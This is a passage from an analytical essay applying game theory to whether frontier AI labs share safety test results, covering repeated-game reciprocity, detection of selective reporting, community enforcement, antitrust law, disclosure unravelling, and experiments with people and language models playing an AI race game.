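Agreeing on test formats is close to pure coordination. Suppose two labs can each measure hacking ability with either of two benchmarks, and both benefit from using the same one because they can then compare scores. Once they do, a lab that switches alone loses that comparison, so it has no reason to switch. Each lab may prefer the benchmark on which its own models do well, but it would still accept the other if it cared more about comparing scores than about looking good.

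Running the tests is partly in a lab's own interest, as it was for OpenAI with Astra. Testing that a lab would do regardless of what other labs do is a habit, like brushing one's teeth, rather than a norm. Rivals are more likely to affect how thoroughly a lab tests than whether it tests, because a lab loses more by testing for another two weeks when a competitor is about to release.

Bad results are the hardest to share. They may be the results a rival most needs to see, since its own model could have the same problems. But they are also the results that could most embarrass the lab sharing them, or show the rival what that lab's new model can do.

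A swap does not solve this problem if a lab can send only its flattering results. Suppose revealing those results does the lab no harm and gives its rival no benefit, so that the bad results account for all of v and c. A lab that hides its bad results still receives the rival's full set and gets 4, while the rival loses 1 and learns nothing. If both labs are honest they get 3 each, and if both hide their bad results they get 0. These are the payoffs in the first column of the first table. The swap is a prisoner's dilemma again because it can exclude a lab that sends nothing, but not one that sends a misleading selection.

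The narrow reading therefore explains well why labs would use common formats, but not why they would reveal bad results. Labs might adopt the same benchmarks without pressure from one another and still withhold their worst scores.

### Five reasons to cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this kind of analysis to AI companies several years before the present labs had models like Astra. They worried that competition would lead companies to spend too little on safety. By "cooperating" they meant keeping up that spending, rather than sharing test results. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to part of the swap.

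| Factor | What it refers to in the swap | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | How likely the rival is to share | At least (c + g)/v for sharing to pay |
| Shared upside | The payoff when both share | v - c = 3 |
| Low exposure | The loss from sharing alone | c = 1, plus g if the gain is positional |
| Low advantage | The payoff from withholding alone | g |
| Shared downside | How bad it is when neither shares | g, or 0 if the gain is positional |

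The factors also affect one another, since a lab has more reason to trust a rival that it sees has less to gain by withholding results. Askell and colleagues thought that companies could build trust by disclosing a little at a time, so that none ever had much to gain from cheating. They also suggested that companies coordinate on particular benchmarks, which is probably the easiest place to start.

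The list shows which changes would help, but not whether they would be enough. Askell and colleagues defined a collective action problem broadly enough to include both an assurance game with too little trust and a prisoner's dilemma. They noted that any solution to the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse. For example, if each lab is confident that the other will share, a swap works when g is small. But when everyone can read the results, a lab does better by withholding even if it is certain its rival will share.

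### How large could the private gain be?

Everything so far depends on g, which nobody has measured for test results. The closest thing is a model of how much labs gain from speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, imagines three labs racing through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The share spent on safety is fixed at 5%.

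A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing sooner improves a lab's chance of winning. Gan assumes that the prize is half of what the labs together stand to gain. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all finish together.

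Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the speed and danger of an unrestrained race. In that race, the labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months, and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a common rule instead set that share at the level best for the labs as a group, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

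Gan then asks why the labs don't slow down on their own. Each lab is a little impatient for its profits and ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others, but these two reasons are far too weak to explain such a fast race. Gan attributes the rest to competition for the prize. Removing that competition alone would close 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule.

That figure depends heavily on the order of the calculation. If the labs first take full account of the danger they create for one another, the prize explains only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. When Gan reduces the risk of an unrestrained race from 75% to 25%, the original figure falls to 69%, the figure for the other order to 20% and the average to 44%.

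Gan says that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The prize also plays a large role partly because Gan set the strength of its reward for speed at a level that makes the labs spend half their computing power on research. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no level produces such a race.

The model gives a rough idea of how large a positional gain might be. If labs start level, finishing a month earlier raises the value of a lab's stake by about 2.5% by improving its odds of winning, not counting the added danger. If the stake were worth $100 billion, a month's lead would be worth about $2.5 billion and a three-day lead about $250 million. Exchanging test results would have to be worth more than that to each lab. Sending results to a rival probably takes closer to three days than a month, but the results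 might also help the rival catch up.

This gain comes entirely from being ahead, so nobody's odds would change if every lab finished a month earlier. Gan therefore finds that if all the labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

This is consistent with the first table, where open results produced a prisoner's dilemma, because Gan considers how fast labs would go if they all published, while the table covers whether a lab would publish. Gan does not claim that openness would enforce itself, and notes that a lab making a secret advance would still improve its odds. Gan is also writing about capability research, not test results. A lab could publish every test result and still keep secret how it built the model.

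### The case that cooperation pays

The private gain might be much smaller than in racing models. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that being first may not be worth much in AI. A company that comes later can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clearer. Some evidence from other industries suggests that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Customers may also pay more for a product they believe is safe, although they can't easily check whether it is.

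Gan's results depend on how strongly the prize rewards speed. If it rewards speed half as strongly, the racing labs devote 8% of their computing power to capability research instead of 50%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. In the swap, sharing becomes an equilibrium again if g is below 3.

A different argument is that an accident could hurt all the labs, so each has a reason to help its rivals avoid one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this idea to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. It calls the race a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, because a war or an AI that nobody could control would endanger both countries. In the paper's example, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more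 than about 11% likely to do the same.

But the game is not necessarily an assurance game just because an accident would hurt everyone. *The Manhattan Trap* also considers a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the same distinction between a "Trust" world, in which two countries can coordinate on a pause, and a "Preemption" world, in which each fears the other's lead more than it fears catastrophe.

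The labs' payoffs can also include a shared loss. Suppose a lab that has not seen its rival's results is more likely to cause an accident, and let s be the rival's expected loss from that accident. When everyone can read any results that are shared, a lab that withholds its own gets 4 - s if its rival shares and -s if it doesn't, while a lab that shares gets 3 or -1 in the same two cases. If s is more than 1, sharing is therefore better whatever the rival does, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

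This would be good for safety, but it would not support Young's account, because a lab in that position would warn a rival that never warned it back. Its behaviour would not depend on what it expected from others. When labs swap results, the shared loss instead raises the largest g at which sharing is an equilibrium from 3 to 3 + s. The exchange would still depend on trust, and a lab left out of it would be more likely to cause the accident everyone fears.

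The size of s is hard to estimate. An accident at one lab could bring strict new rules for all of them, or it could send that lab's customers to its rivals, in which case s might be negative. In Gan's model, the labs race even though a catastrophe would destroy all of them, because each considers only its own losses.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that the size of the danger can change the kind of game AI companies are playing. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

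When the danger is low, permanent restraint is not an equilibrium if the companies start level. When the danger is high, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would do better by slowing down for a while. In between, both are equilibria, and the companies prefer restraint. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by first slowing down until the rival catches up. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both companies racing.

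Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide a new model until they release it. A company can then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out. In part of the range where restraint is possible, restraint lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. Both companies may therefore gain by committing to reveal their progress before release, though in those cases the commitment works only because a company that discovers it has fallen behind will start racing too.

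## What rivals can do to each other without an enforcer

A lab that withholds its test results today may want its rivals' results again when it tests its next model, and by then they may refuse to share them. That risk can keep a lab sharing even when withholding would benefit it in any single round of testing.

### Sharing for as long as the other lab shares

In the payoff model's dilemma, each lab gets 3 if both share and 0 if neither does. A lab that shares alone gets -1, while its rival gets 4 by withholding. Suppose the withholding lab also makes a private gain of 2, for a total of 6, but only for as long as its rival keeps sharing.

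Now suppose the two labs play one round for each new model. Each lab shares until the other withholds, then never shares again. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a lab gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If both labs keep sharing, each gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 - δ). A lab that withholds gets 6 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good as withholding if 3/(1 - δ) ≥ 6, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

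The general threshold is the extra payoff from cheating once, divided by the difference between the cheating payoff and the payoff after cooperation collapses. Here that is (6 - 3)/(6 - 0) = 0.5. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, uses the same formula. With its payoffs of 37 for cheating, 30 for joint cooperation and 17 for joint defection, the threshold is 0.35.

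The threshold depends a lot on the payoff after sharing collapses. If the private gain of 2 continued after the rival stopped sharing, a lab that cheated would still get 2 in every later round, and the threshold would rise to (6 - 3)/(6 - 2) = 0.75.

Even a required discount factor of 0.75 is easy to meet for a company that expects to stay in business. A lab that discounts the future at 20% a year and releases a model every two months has a discount factor of about 0.97.

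Repetition also changes the kind of game the labs are playing. The table gives a lab's total payoff over all rounds when each lab either follows the grim trigger or always withholds.

| What the two labs do | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both follow the rule | 7.5 | 15 |
| This lab follows the rule, the rival always withholds | -1 | -1 |
| This lab always withholds, the rival follows the rule | 6 | 6 |
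| Both always withhold | 0 | 0 |

The repeated game is an assurance game, although each round alone is a prisoner's dilemma. When δ is 0.6, a lab should follow the rule if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to follow it. When δ is 0.8, the threshold falls to 10%. On the broad reading, Young's account can therefore cover a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that expects others to share conditionally wants to do the same.

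A lab may still expect its rival not to share, since "neither shares" remains an equilibrium however patient the labs are. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier experiments on repeated games, noting that people rarely cooperate much unless cooperation can be an equilibrium, and that even then a lot depends on what they believe about each other.

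### When rivals may not notice

So far the rival has noticed at once. Suppose instead that it catches a withholding lab with probability q in each round, and that sharing then ends for good. Let W be the total value of withholding in every round. The lab gets 6 now and, if the rival has not caught it, faces the same situation again in the next round:

W = 6 + δ(1 - q)W, so W = 6/(1 - δ(1 - q)).

Sharing is at least as good as withholding when 3/(1 - δ) ≥ W, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). The threshold is the same for a lab that plans to withhold once and then go back to sharing. The last column below repeats the calculation with a private gain of 8, so that a lab that withholds alone gets 12.

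| Chance of catching a withholding lab, per round | Discount factor needed, gain of 2 | Discount factor needed, gain of 8 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0% | out of reach | out of reach |

With no chance of detection, the threshold is 1, which no lab meets because every lab values the next round slightly less than this one. But impatience isn't the main obstacle for a lab with a discount factor of 0.97, which would share even if its rivals had only about a 3% chance of catching it in each round, or 9% with the larger gain.

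Selective reporting could push q down towards zero, because a file without a lab's two worst scores looks much like an honest one. Rivals can run their own tests once the model is on sale. If they find a dangerous ability that the lab never mentioned, they have grounds for suspicion but not proof, since the lab may have missed it. They also can't check what an earlier version did before the lab fixed it, or what the model did inside the lab with its safeguards off.

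Without proof, a lab may also suspect the other wrongly. If this happens in 5% of rounds, a rule of stopping for good would end the exchange after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheated. The labs could suspend sharing for a while instead. When detection is certain, a one-round suspension is too short, because a lab that cheats gains 3 now and loses only 3 later. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62. When q is 0.25 and δ is 0.9, the suspension has to last six rounds, or about a year if the labs release a model every two months.

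### Hidden progress and the wish to go second

If a rival finds out late, its response may also no longer hurt the other company. This can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's race model when companies hide new AI models until deployment. If one company secretly develops at speed 1 while its rival keeps to g, the slower pace of safety research, the first company is ahead by L(1 - g) when the rival finds out after a lag of L. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races at full speed.

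Their formula shows how much the lag matters. With the profit, discounting and safety-research values from one of their examples, plus an assumed constant disaster rate of 0.75 whenever a company is ahead of safety research, restraint is worth 0.400 to each company. Racing is worth 0.364 if the rival sees it at once and 0.444 if the rival never does. Restraint can therefore last only up to some maximum lag between these extremes.

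When the disaster rate is above a certain level, restraint is an equilibrium at any lag, and the strategy that supports it contains no threat. Each company keeps to the safe pace whatever the other has done, because racing alone would be too dangerous for it. This restraint is the closest this literature comes to the narrow reading of Young, where people conform without anyone having to respond to a defector. It requires that the danger be large and that the companies know it is. Both companies racing is also an equilibrium, under the looser definition of equilibrium that this version of the model uses.

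Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that faster detection can undermine restraint. They study two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides, irreversibly, to stop. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and thinks the other might be a type that never stops. With too little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With an intermediate level of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first. Speeding up detection further restores that equilibrium.

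Labs sharing test results could face the same temptation. If each lab can confirm within an hour that the other's file has arrived, each has a reason to wait for the other's before sending its own. An intermediary who releases both files together would remove that reason.

### Is it punishment to stop sharing?

If a lab expects a rival to withhold again, it gets 0 by no longer sharing and -1 by continuing to share, so it would stop even if it had no wish to punish the rival. This makes a threat to stop sharing more believable than, say, a threat to sue, because suing would cost the lab money.

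For the rival, though, the effect is the same as a penalty, because it loses 3 in every later round. The prospect of that loss kept it sharing results. Panther calls this second-party control. Unlike a driver who switches to the wrong side of the road, a lab that withholds results is better off until somebody reacts.

Suppose the other labs cannot react and go on sharing whatever one lab does. For that lab, withholding for ever is worth 6/(1 - δ) and sharing for ever is worth 3/(1 - δ). Withholding is worth twice as much at every discount factor δ, so patience does not change which choice is better. In a true dilemma, a sharing norm can therefore survive without a third-party enforcer only if the other labs respond to withholding or something outside the exchange, such as the judgement of customers, staff or the press, makes up the difference.

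Even when labs are free to respond to cheating, they may not want to. Once one lab has caught another, both get 0 per round if the exchange stays closed and 3 if they forgive and start again. A lab that expects its rivals to forgive it for this reason has less to fear from being caught. The labs can partly fix this by requiring amends. If the offender must send its full results for one round and receive nothing, it gets -1 in that round instead of 3. This deters cheating if δ is at least 0.75 and detection is certain. The injured lab receives results without sending any, so it has no reason to waive the penalty.

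Labs have another reason not to carry out the threat to stop sharing, because a rival cut off from warnings may cause an accident that hurts everyone. Let s be the loss a lab expects from leaving its rival uninformed. If s is above 1, a lab whose rival withholds results still does better to keep sharing. If s is also below 3, the rival does better to keep withholding. The threat is then not credible, and the lab that cares less about appearances free-rides on the other's results.

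To avoid this, a lab could warn every rival about urgent dangers and withhold only routine results from an offender. But routine results may be worth too little for the threat of losing them to deter anyone.

### When there are more than two labs

When there are several labs, one might cheat a rival and go on trading with the rest. The economist Michihiro Kandori studied this problem in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). In his model, members of a community meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, and the same two people may not meet again for a long time. Victims therefore can't rely on punishing the person who cheated them directly.

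Kandori showed that cooperation can still be an equilibrium even if people know only what has happened to them. Each person cooperates until someone cheats them, then cheats everyone they meet. Defection spreads until the whole community has stopped cooperating, and the first cheater loses along with everyone else. If four labs meet in random pairs, there is a two-in-three chance that all four have cheated or been cheated by the end of the round after the first defection.

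Kandori found that this drastic threat works only if people care enough about the future and a victim is willing to cheat others in turn, even when continuing to cooperate might preserve some cooperation in the group. A single mistake would have the same effect as deliberate cheating.

His second arrangement is more practical. Each member has a label showing whether they are in good standing. A member who cheats loses that standing for a fixed time, and others may defect against them during that time without losing their own. Members therefore punish the offender, and they need to know only the label of whoever they are dealing with.

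Frontier labs are few and know each other by name, so they don't need an infection to identify a cheat. They do need something like the labels, because if OpenAI withheld test results from Google, Anthropic could respond only if it heard about it and believed Google's version. An industry body could record who had sent what. It could not penalise anyone, so it would not be a third-party enforcer in the full sense, but the labs would still rely on an outsider to tell them whom to exclude.

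If the labs publish their results instead of sending them privately, they can deprive a cheat only by depriving every honest lab as well.

### A race that might end

These calculations assume that another round may always follow. If every lab knew which round was the last, each would withhold its results in that round, since nobody could respond afterwards. Labs would then expect no sharing in the last round whatever happened before, so the threat of withholding would not deter anyone in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first. People don't follow this reasoning strictly. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that they cooperate a good deal early in games with a known end and that cooperation breaks down late. Language models that played 15 rounds without being told the number of rounds cooperated in 89% to 95% of choices right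 up to the end.

Nobody knows when or whether the AI race will end, but a lab may think that one company will soon pull so far ahead that the others' results no longer matter to it. A chance of that in each round has the same effect as making the lab more impatient. With a private gain of 2, the lab with a discount factor of 0.97 whose rivals have a 25% chance of catching it will share as long as it thinks the chance of the race ending after any given round is below about 17%. With a gain of 8, the limit is about 5%. The 5% limit may be more relevant, because a lead is probably worth most when labs think the race is nearly over.

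Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found that a large prize can stop simple reciprocity from working at all. In their model, two teams race over many rounds. Safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe development may end in a disaster that wipes out the team's own winnings. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the teams face a dilemma when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. They would do better if both were safe, but teams that copy successful behaviour drift towards unsafe development.

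A strategy that starts safe and then copies the other team's last move sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but adding it made no difference here. This is probably because the copying team responds a round late, and by then the unsafe team has a lead that wins the prize.

The model then lets safe teams slow an unsafe one down by giving up some of their own speed. The paper's practical examples include refusing to share or collaborate. When the prize is large, a penalty that slows both teams equally and is enough to stop the unsafe one favours safety throughout the dilemma range. The punishing team ends up worse off than the team it punishes, since it has also spent resources on safety, but punishers still do well because of their matches with each other.

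Punishing every unsafe team can also go too far, because in the model some risk-taking benefits society when the risk is low. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets teams choose whether to promise to be safe. A promise binds only if both teams make it, and only teams that break a binding promise face a penalty. In one version, the rival team imposes the penalty and loses some speed by doing so, while in the second an outside institution imposes it.

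Both versions gave good results for society across the range of risks. So in this model an outside enforcer isn't essential, even though some teams promise and behave safely but leave the punishing to others.

However, the result depends on a strong form of peer punishment. In one setting, the punisher lowers its own speed by 0.3 to cut the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. It is hard to see how a lab could slow a rival by two-thirds just by withholding its test results. The teams in the model also see every unsafe choice right after the round, and it would be much harder for labs to detect selective reporting that reliably and quickly.

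### How people and language models play the race

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows what people do when no one outside the game can penalise them. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. In each round, a player who chose Safe earned 1 if the opponent also chose Safe and 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one. The player who had gone further at the end won 100, and players who tied split the prize. A player who had a setback lost everything they had earned, and the probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe.

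With these payoffs, an opponent's response can remove the gain from choosing Unsafe. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds, the average length. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize and can expect about 99. If the opponent instead responds by choosing Unsafe once in the next round, the players tie again and the first player can expect only 54.

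The uncertain end weakens this slightly, because from the fifth round on the race could stop before the opponent responds. With that chance included, choosing Unsafe for the first time in round five is worth about 61 on average, slightly more than staying Safe.

When a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players may have been reacting to each other, but some pairs may also be more reckless than others, which would make partners' choices look alike even if neither reacted. Allowing for such differences between pairs reduced the figure to about 1.3, which fell just short of statistical significance. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than those in the other two groups.

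The experiment gives some support to the idea that rivals respond to each other in kind, but it doesn't show that the prospect of such a response deters unsafe choices. More than half of all choices in the first five rounds were Unsafe, even though players could see each other's moves perfectly, which frontier labs can't do.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same race with seven language models in place of people (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). They compared 60 records of play from each model with the 340 human records.

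| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Players with similar averages could also behave differently. The opponent's last move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was. When the researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, human games appeared in all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, each of which began with both players choosing Safe.

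It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. When the researchers tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Showing it the arithmetic for each round raised its Unsafe rate from 52% to 61%. A low Unsafe rate may therefore reflect the word "Safe" more than any view about reciprocity, and none of these results is a good guide to how the companies that built the models would behave.

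### What antitrust law allows

Companies in a price-fixing cartel also keep it going by watching each other and retaliating against any that break the agreement. The grim trigger works as well for keeping prices high as for sharing test results, so competition authorities have good reason to be wary of it.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter labs from testing jointly or sharing information, even if their fears are unfounded. The concerns he examines include agreements to restrict output and exchanges of competitively sensitive information. A test result can be competitively sensitive because a rival may learn from it what the next model can do and roughly when it will be ready.

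The law usually lets a lab decide on its own to stop sharing with a rival that cheats. If several labs agree to cut the rival off, however, a court might treat their agreement as an illegal group boycott. Carrying out the two-lab threat therefore carries fairly little legal risk, while community enforcement of the kind Kandori described is riskier unless each lab decides independently.

The dispute became public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could talk about safety. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for one, according to the Bloomberg report *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026). He pointed to airlines as an industry whose members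 already help each other on safety.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The suit concerns a slowdown, so it may settle little about sharing test results. But if public statements can lead to a lawsuit, a lab's lawyers will probably closely examine a private exchange of test results.

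A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff comes much closer to the sharing norm. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes the effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. In mid-September, Claims Journal reported that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing by the end of the year.

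Much of the opposition is to something broader than sharing test results. The companies requested an exemption that covered a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also propose a structure for safety talks.

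For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. One answer it suggested to them was that existing antitrust principles are enough without an exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Regulators may soon make the limits clearer, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

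Until then, legal doubt makes sharing less attractive. If it lowers the payoff from joint sharing by 1 and leaves the payoff from withholding unchanged, the discount factor a lab needs to keep sharing rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when detection is certain, and from 0.8 to 0.89 when q is 0.25. Legal doubt also makes withholding harder to detect, because a lab hiding a bad result can blame its lawyers, and its rivals will find it hard to tell whether that is the real reason.

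## Reputation, signals and internal standards

Customers, investors, staff and journalists, as well as rivals, might notice that a lab has stopped releasing test results. The lab may care more about what they conclude than about losing access to a rival's results. Young says that people keep to signalling norms because others interpret deviations negatively. A guest who eats peas with his fingers harms nobody, as Young noted in 2007, but the other guests may start to doubt whether he is reliable in more important dealings.

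### How silence becomes bad news

Two economists showed in 1981 how this kind of interpretation could make sellers reveal even unflattering facts. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Customers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, customers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number.

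The same reasoning applies to labs. Suppose each model's test results give it a grade of A, B, C or D, worth 4, 3, 2 or 1 to customers, and each grade is equally common. Customers value a model with an unpublished grade at the average value of all models with unpublished grades.

| Grades still unpublished | Value of a model with no grade | Gain to the best of these labs from publishing |
|---|---:|---:|
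| A, B, C and D | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B, C and D | 2 | 1 |
| C and D | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| D only | 1 | 0 |

Labs with an A have the most to gain, so suppose they publish first. Silence is then worth only 2, so labs with a B publish to avoid being taken for a C or D, and then labs with a C publish too. Only labs with a D have no reason to publish, so customers can infer that a silent lab has a D. Economists call this process unravelling.

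*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any fact about his product but cannot lie. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something, the buyer assumes the hidden fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to report everything.

This fits Young's account of norms a little awkwardly, because he requires a norm to have an alternative that would also sustain itself. The best choice for a lab with a C does depend on what the others do, since silence is worth 2.5 if nobody publishes and 1.5 once the labs with As and Bs have. But a lab with an A publishes whatever the others do, so universal silence is not an equilibrium. Milgrom does find another equilibrium, in which buyers ignore every report and the salesman says nothing useful, but he sets it aside because a buyer who received precise and relevant information would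 use it. If the argument held in full, customers' reasoning would be enough to explain why labs publish, without a norm.

### Why a lab might stay silent anyway

The argument rarely holds in full. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind it, and several of them fit AI testing badly.

Customers have to be able to trust what a lab does publish. Grossman contrasts a box labelled "ten oranges", which anyone can check by counting, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A score on a public benchmark is fairly similar to the label on the box, because outsiders can rerun the test after release. A claim that the lab tested its safeguards thoroughly is more like the doctor's claim. Outside evaluators could help, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of 12 AI providers had committed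 to letting evaluators report independently and without suppression.

Both economists also assume that sellers do not lie. Grossman has in mind laws against fraud or a warranty that the buyer can enforce, while Milgrom mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. No regulator in their models makes the seller publish anything, but a court may still punish a false statement. This is weaker than a rule requiring disclosure, but it still involves an enforcer.

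Publishing must also have only small drawbacks for the lab. If the drawbacks reduce each gain in the table by 0.6, the gains fall to 0.9, 0.4 and -0.1, so labs with a C stay silent along with those with a D. For an AI lab, the drawbacks may be greatest when the results are bad. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that details of safeguards, or of how a developer stress-tests them, could expose weaknesses to attackers. It also says developers are likely to be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards.

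A lab's silence is suspicious only if people know it has results to report. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad information about their own quality can hide among sellers who have no information, as *Certification Design with Common Values* explains. Suppose half the labs ran no test and their models are worth 2.5 on average. If labs with As and Bs publish, a silent lab's model is worth about 2.17 on average. That is more than a C is worth, so a lab with a C prefers to say nothing. In this example, labs with a C start hiding their results once more than a third of labs have none.

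A lab could also avoid the problem by not testing. Dranove and Jin describe models in which sellers who must disclose everything they find choose to find out less. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects. Customers who punished labs for hiding results but not for failing to test would likewise encourage labs to test less.

One remedy is to publicise the fact that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses agreements for outside evaluators to work within a developer. Such an agreement could let the developer block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. Readers would then know that the results existed and could be suspicious if they never appeared. This works much less well for tests a lab runs on its own, because nobody outside knows what to ask for.

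Even a long report can leave out the worst findings. In a variation of Milgrom's model, the salesman has N pieces of evidence but the buyer can take in only k of them, and in one equilibrium the salesman always presents the k most favorable. If a lab has ten equally informative results and readers can absorb three, it reports the three most favorable, and sensible readers assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those. Readers know how the lab chose, but they still don't learn what was wrong with the AI model.

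### Are people suspicious enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory experiment that removed most of these complications. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or leave the report blank. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If everyone reasoned as Grossman expects, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would treat a blank as a 1. A receiver who didn't consider the sender's motives would respond to a blank by guessing 3, the average.

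Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would respond, and those who withheld more did so in line with their predictions.

In the four-grade example, a lab with a C gains from silence only if many customers are trusting. If trusting customers value any silent lab's model at 2.5 and the rest assume the worst, silence is worth more than the C's value of 2 only when over two-thirds of customers are trusting. But labs with a D gain from silence if any customers are trusting, and their results matter most for safety. Customers of AI labs also get poor feedback, since they may never learn what a silent lab found.

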